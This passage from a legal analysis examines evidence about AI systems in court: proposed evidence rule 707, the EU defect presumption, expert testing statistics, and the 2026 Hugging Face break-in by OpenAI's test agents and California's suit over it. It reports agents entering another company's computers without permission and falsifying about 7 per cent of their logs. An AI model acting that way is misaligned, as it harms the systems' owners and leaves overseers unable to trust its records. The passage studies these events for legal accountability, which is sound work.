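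Opponents also feared that the rule would let in more unreliable evidence. The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) warned that it would do so by giving parties a way to avoid calling an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* (2026). Roth has the stronger argument if judges would otherwise admit the AI output without testing its reliability, as she says they can.

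In response, the committee revised the draft to cover only artificial intelligence, require advance notice to the other side and ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation studies. Under a draft note, judges should consider what records the system keeps and deletes, whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output, and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to the system. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually find that its method has not met the test. The party offering the evidence could still succeed by having an expert describe how developers trained the system and show that it makes few errors.

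This approach would favour software with good validation studies and count restrictions on access against a vendor. In the TrueAllele dispute, for example, the prosecution could cite the studies, and the defence could point to the strict terms for inspecting the code.

On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to publish the revised rule for now and arranged to discuss it with technical experts and lawyers at an October symposium. The symposium was to consider whether the rule was needed at all, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* from LCJ, a coalition of large companies and law firms. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they revive it, no version could take effect until more than three years after May 2026, according to Bloomberg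 Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

### The European Union's presumption of a defect

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) helps claimants who cannot get enough evidence. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly counts software as a product. An injured person must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But the directive gives her two kinds of help, which member states must write into national law.

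The first is disclosure. If the pharmacy's customer lived in Germany, she could use her screenshots and medical records to show that her claim was plausible. The court could then order the chatbot's developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its logs and its tests of dosage questions. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the developer to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which could matter a great deal if the developer would otherwise hand over unlabelled logs. This disclosure is narrower than American discovery but would give German claimants much more evidence than they usually get.

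The second is a set of presumptions. The court must presume that the chatbot was defective if the developer fails to disclose the evidence, if the customer shows that the chatbot did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the customer shows that an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

A further presumption applies even if the developer has disclosed everything it should. The customer might have all the logs but still be unable to prove why the model recommended a triple dose. The court must presume a defect if technical or scientific complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove and she shows that it is likely. It can presume the causal link on the same basis. Under the directive's preamble, a claimant need not explain an AI system's particular characteristics to show that proof is excessively difficult. The company can rebut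 any of these presumptions.

The presumption's effect will depend largely on what national courts mean by "likely". If they take it to mean more than 50 per cent, the presumption will add little in a country such as Ireland, where civil claimants normally have to prove only that their case is more probable than not. It would help more in Germany, where judges normally have to be firmly convinced. The directive covers only certain kinds of harm to individuals, including death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property, so rejected job applicants could not use it to claim discrimination, nor could GEMA use it to claim copyright infringement.

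### How strict should the judge be?

Anyone can generate thousands of chatbot answers in an afternoon, so a weak experiment is easy to run and can look impressive. A juror who hears that 10 per cent of answers were dangerous may not think to ask how many batches the expert left out. Cross-examination can expose some of these faults, but only if the other side has the records. Strict gatekeeping therefore protects defendants against bad tests. It also protects claimants, because companies hire experts to test their own products.

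Rule 702's requirement of sufficient data mainly burdens people who cannot get access to the system. The Workday applicants' expert, for example, reportedly had no data on ages. A judge who excluded such an expert's opinion for lack of data might be applying the rule correctly, but the exclusion would not show whether the software discriminates. It could also end the case, as it did in *Daubert*.

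It makes sense to be strict about faults the expert could have avoided, such as unsaved prompts and unreported failures, because an expert can record both with little effort and no company can prevent it. Gaps the opponent created need a different response. Rule 702 has no exception for an expert whom the other side denied access, so a US judge would have to act earlier, by ordering the company to preserve the old model or let the expert run it. If the model is gone, the judge could still allow a narrower opinion. The pharmacy expert might testify that the current chatbot gives dangerous answers 4 per cent of the time, without claiming that the version the customer used did the same.

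The European presumption goes further and shifts the risk of error to the company. Suppose 100 claimants each show a 60 per cent likelihood of a defect, and the technology makes firmer proof impossible. If courts demand firmer proof anyway, about 60 claimants who were right about the defect will lose. If courts presume a defect and the companies cannot rebut it, companies will answer for a defect that did not exist in about 40 cases. A company that has kept its logs and old models has a better chance of rebutting the presumption, which gives developers a reason to preserve them before anyone sues.

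## What each kind of evidence can and cannot show

A test may meet every requirement of Rule 702 and still not measure what the jury has to decide. The pharmacy customer, for example, needs the log as well as her expert's failure rate, and probably the company's emails to show that it knew of the danger. Even then, a jury would have to judge what she would have done if the answer had been safe.

| Evidence | What it shows directly | What an expert or jury must infer | How it can mislead | Case |
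|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | The rules that programmers wrote | How often a rule changed a result | A striking fault may rarely matter, and a reader can miss others | New York's FST |
| Device data | What one machine detected and did | Why it did not respond differently, and whether a better design would have | Files go missing, and a video made from them can suggest more than they contain | *Benavides v. Tesla* |
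| Chat logs | What the user and the chatbot wrote | How the replies affected the user | Each side quotes selectively, and deletion or redaction can distort a sample | *Raine v. OpenAI* |
| Prompted tests | What a model can produce | How often ordinary users see it | The expert may leave out failed attempts or use prompts no customer would write | Exhibit J in *The New York Times v. OpenAI* |
| Outcome statistics | A gap between groups | What caused the gap | The groups may differ in ways the data does not record | *Mobley v. Workday* |
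| Internal documents | What staff wrote about their tests, beliefs and aims | Whether the system behaved as they thought | The frankest messages may be missing | *Musk v. OpenAI* |

Evidence about a single event and evidence about how often such events happen cannot replace each other. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations, its rarity does not lessen the injury to the person who received it. But one terrible conversation is weak evidence that a product endangers people generally, which matters when a judge has to decide whether to make a company change the product.

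### Internal messages: *Musk v. OpenAI*

Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman for turning a nonprofit into a business. The trial began in Oakland, California, on April 27, 2026. Musk wanted both men removed and more than $130 billion returned to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026).

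Much of the evidence in the OpenAI trial was private writing. *The OpenAI trial and the end of 'informal' communications* (Rubinowitz, 2026) describes lawyers spending days taking jurors through Brockman's handwritten journal. In one entry Brockman predicted that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". When Musk complained to Altman in 2022 of a "bait and switch", Altman replied, "I agree it feels bad." Musk's own messages also hurt his case, including one from 2016 in which he told a colleague that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake.

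Rubinowitz, a product liability lawyer, argues that jurors trust informal messages more than formal documents because people write them without regulators or lawsuits in mind. That makes them good evidence of motive, although a diary can record a passing mood or a plan the writer later dropped. But none of the messages he quotes describes how an OpenAI model behaved.

The trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI produced no finding about motive. After three weeks of testimony, the jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and they never reached his underlying allegations, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict, citing "a substantial amount of evidence" for it. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

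Internal documents reveal more about a system when they record tests. The Idaho budget records, for example, showed how many participants the state had left out of its calculations. An engineer's message that a model "seems fine" would mainly show what the engineer believed.

The surviving messages may also be unrepresentative. According to Rubinowitz, a federal judge sanctioned Google in 2023 for letting employees' chats auto-delete every 24 hours during a lawsuit, and found that the company "intended to subvert the discovery process". OpenAI (2026), in a separate case over the business of Musk's AI company xAI, accuses its opponents of destroying evidence by using disappearing messages. If employees have their frankest discussions in messages that disappear, the remaining emails will make the company look more innocent than it was.

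### Systems that change or disappear

Software can change many times before a lawsuit reaches trial. The jury in *Benavides* heard evidence in 2025 about a car that had crashed in 2019. An expert who can test only a later version has to argue that nothing relevant changed in between, and the company may be the only one that knows whether that is true.

If the company retrains its chatbot after the pharmacy customer's injury, it becomes harder to prove how the earlier version behaved, because a new test may find no dangerous answers. US federal courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a later improvement to prove that the earlier version was defective, because that would discourage companies from improving their products. But if the company disputes that a safer design was possible, the plaintiff can use the improvement to show that it was.

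Even an investigation that begins within weeks can be too late for experiments on the model involved. In July 2026 AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking ability. Three outside researchers began work at OpenAI about two weeks after the break-in ended. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their results. The researchers had extensive records of what the agents did, but they could not run the main model because OpenAI had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" it. They therefore could not repeat the task with different instructions to see what would have changed.

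Withdrawing a dangerous model is sensible, and keeping an encrypted copy is far better for later litigants than deleting the model. If the company also kept the surrounding software and settings, an expert could reconstruct the system much more faithfully, since the weights alone do not determine what a deployed system does.

### How many runs are enough?

An expert with the right version can still miss a rare failure. As in the test of 710 articles, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the failure rate. That gives these figures:

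| True failure rate | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Chance of seeing none in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 61% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 95% |

A company's expert could honestly report 50 safe answers from a chatbot that fails once in 100 runs. If 50,000 customers asked it the same question, about 500 would get a dangerous answer.

Measuring a failure rate takes many more runs than observing one failure. An expert who finds three failures in 299 runs can conclude only that the true rate is probably between 0.2 and 2.9 per cent. Estimating a rate of 1 per cent to within about a fifth of its value would take around 100 failures, or about 10,000 runs. That is feasible for a short question to a chatbot, but it may be impossible for an event like the Hugging Face break-in, which involved hundreds of agents working together over several days.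 Running one agent 299 times would not recreate the conditions that the other agents had produced.

### Experts chosen by the parties

In the United States each side normally chooses and pays its own experts, which can distort the evidence even if every expert is honest. Suppose five qualified experts would estimate the rate of dangerous answers at 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 per cent. The customer's lawyers will prefer the expert who says 6, and the company's lawyers will prefer the one who says 2, so the jury will hear only the two extremes.

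Lawyers can hire a consultant to run a test privately. If the result is unfavourable, they can choose not to call the consultant as a witness, and the other side can learn the consultant's opinion only in exceptional circumstances. The tests that reach a jury are therefore likely to be more favourable to the party presenting them than the full set it commissioned.

An expert paid by one side can still be right. Adams was working for the defence when he found FST's deletion rule, and anyone could later confirm that it was there. Concessions are particularly useful because an expert has little reason to invent a point that harms the client. Moore made such a concession in *Benavides*, as did the plaintiffs' expert in *Kadrey*.

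English and German courts reduce the effect of this choice by using joint or court-appointed experts. But when there is only one expert, perhaps nobody else with the same access will look for that expert's mistakes.

### Which harms reach court

The number of lawsuits about a product is a poor measure of how often it fails, because people sue only if they know they have been harmed, suspect the software and can find a lawyer willing to take the case. Adam Raine's parents found his chatbot conversations on his devices, but a family that could not unlock a phone might never learn that a chatbot was involved. A million people may each lose too little to justify the legal costs of suing, even if their losses add up to more harm than a fatal crash.

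Settlements remove some cases before trial. Suppose 100 people sue over the same product, 40 with strong evidence and 60 with weak evidence. The company settles 36 of the strong cases and 20 of the weak ones, leaving 4 strong and 40 weak cases for trial. If every strong case succeeds and every weak one fails, the company wins 40 of 44 trials, or 91 per cent, although 40 per cent of the original claims had strong evidence. Real companies may choose less systematically, and some settle weak claims because it is cheaper. Still, Tesla's two early trial victories over Autopilot meant little without the evidence in the cases it settled.

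Governments and campaign groups can bring cases that no injured individual would. Florida's attorney general, for example, has opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's alleged advice to the suspect in a university shooting. Faegre Drinker reports that prosecutors have demanded OpenAI's internal training materials on users' threats of harm. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT gave only factual answers available from public sources.

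### What stays secret

A count of sealed court documents would understate how much expert evidence the public never sees, because many expert reports never enter the court file. If 60 of 100 cases with expert reports settle before anyone files the reports, and judges seal the reports in ten of the other 40, the sealing rate is 25 per cent, but the public cannot read the reports in 70 of the 100 cases.

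Until the judge in the FST case lifted the protective order, Adams could not tell defendants in other cases what he had found, and independent researchers could not measure how much the deletion rule mattered.

Settlements can have a similar effect. The settlement with Character.AI ended the case over Sewell Setzer's death without a finding, so another family would have to prove from the beginning how the company's chatbots behaved. A judge can reduce this repetition by letting lawyers share protected material with people bringing similar claims, though that would not help independent researchers.

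### Looking inside a model's calculations

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour by examining the calculations inside it. The Munich court did not require this kind of evidence in *GEMA*, where the model's outputs were enough. The published accounts of *Kadrey* and *Getty* describe evidence about outputs and training. They mention no expert who traced a particular answer through the weights.

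Such a method would be more useful for proving cause. Suppose an expert suspects that the pharmacy chatbot recommended a triple dose because it mistook the customer for a doctor. The expert might find a pattern of internal activity that normally appears when a user is a doctor, suppress it and see whether the dangerous answer disappears. This test would require the weights of the version that answered the customer. A judge applying Rule 702 would also want to know how often the method identifies the wrong cause. The expert could measure that by building known faults into test models and checking whether the method finds them.

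Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and Wijk and colleagues had access to this text. A jury can follow it much more easily than billions of weights, but it is another output of the model and may leave out something that influenced the result. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on "model forensics", warns that a harmful action alone does not show that a model knowingly acted against its developer's wishes. In most earlier cases that researchers investigated closely, they found a benign explanation. A plaintiff may therefore struggle to prove that a chatbot "deceived" her, but she may not need to, because a product can be defective regardless of any motives it may have.

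### Voluntary access after the Hugging Face break-in

The Hugging Face case allows an unusually direct comparison between an investigation a company permits and one the law compels. No US law required OpenAI to disclose as much as it did, as Platformer points out. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days there over three visits and published their report on August 26, 2026, 44 days after the break-in ended.

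They obtained about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and they questioned nine OpenAI researchers. Few plaintiffs have obtained so much evidence so quickly. At first they had only about 285 records, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the limitations, OpenAI supplied 1,196 records chosen by a simpler and broader search. To check how complete the records were, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that had written it. They estimated that they had a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the main channel.

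OpenAI set the dates the researchers could investigate, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate or how the behaviour had arisen in training. A court considering whether OpenAI was negligent would want to know both. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The researchers say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

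They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge considering whether their report might deter companies from inviting outsiders in future. This affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An expert hired for a lawsuit has a different incentive, to please the client, and opposing lawyers can question the expert about it under oath.

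Agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the records. The researchers found only small, obvious examples, but could not rule out others. Courts usually treat a log as a record of what a system did, but that assumption is less safe if the system can alter the log.

Senator Blumenthal's office (2026), citing The New York Times, wrote that OpenAI had "dictated the terms of the audit" and allowed data from only a single week. The researchers' account partly supports this. The agreed period covered 18 days, but virtually all the data came from the last seven. They also describe OpenAI's staff as forthcoming and say the company repeatedly provided more data when asked. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) calls the investigation incomplete and limited in scope, and the researchers' own list of limitations supports that description.

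Members of Congress who asked for more had little success. Representative Casar's office complained that OpenAI had not released the logs he requested and had instead referred him to material it had already published. Altman declined an invitation to testify at a Senate hearing (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Unlike a subpoena, a legislator's request does not legally require anyone to provide evidence.

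### California's suit against OpenAI

In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to keep everything related to the break-in (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). California opened a formal investigation that month and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

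On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a state court in San Francisco. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he challenges. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the state was singling the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

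California also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It says the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) also reports this allegation. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. If California's account is accurate, its subpoenas had produced far less detail about the agents than the researchers got by invitation. A company can resist a subpoena for months, and it has more reason to be cautious with an official who may sue it than with researchers whose report it can redact.

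But the state did learn something relevant to whether the July incident was part of a wider pattern, a subject outside the seven questions the researchers were allowed to investigate. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. How serious that is depends on what OpenAI counted as a loss of control, which could range from a harmless breach of the test rules to another break-in.

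The lawsuit gives California stronger tools for getting evidence. The state can request internal emails and monitoring records from before the break-in, and depose the people who decided to run the tests. If OpenAI refuses, a judge can decide whether the request is justified and punish the company if it disobeys the ruling. A campaign group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, has filed a separate suit over the same incident, which could also produce evidence. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. Liu reports that OpenAI calls that suit "completely without merit".

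Any expert in these cases would struggle to read all the records. If the 1,300 records averaged two million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 65 years. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, using one of the models involved in the incident. The researchers say the agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. A litigation expert might need permission to use AI in this way. In March 2026 a federal judge in Kansas, in a case about industrial pollution, required five business days' notice before anyone used an AI tool on discovery material. If the other side objects, nobody may use the tool until the parties resolve the dispute, according to Faegre Drinker.

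A court could also give experts access to the model that Wijk and colleagues could not test. OpenAI described it as encrypted, not destroyed, and the attorneys general had asked the company to preserve all related material. A judge could order a supervised test on computers without an internet connection, with experts from both sides present. The experts could change the agents' instructions or the safeguards and measure whether the behaviour changed.
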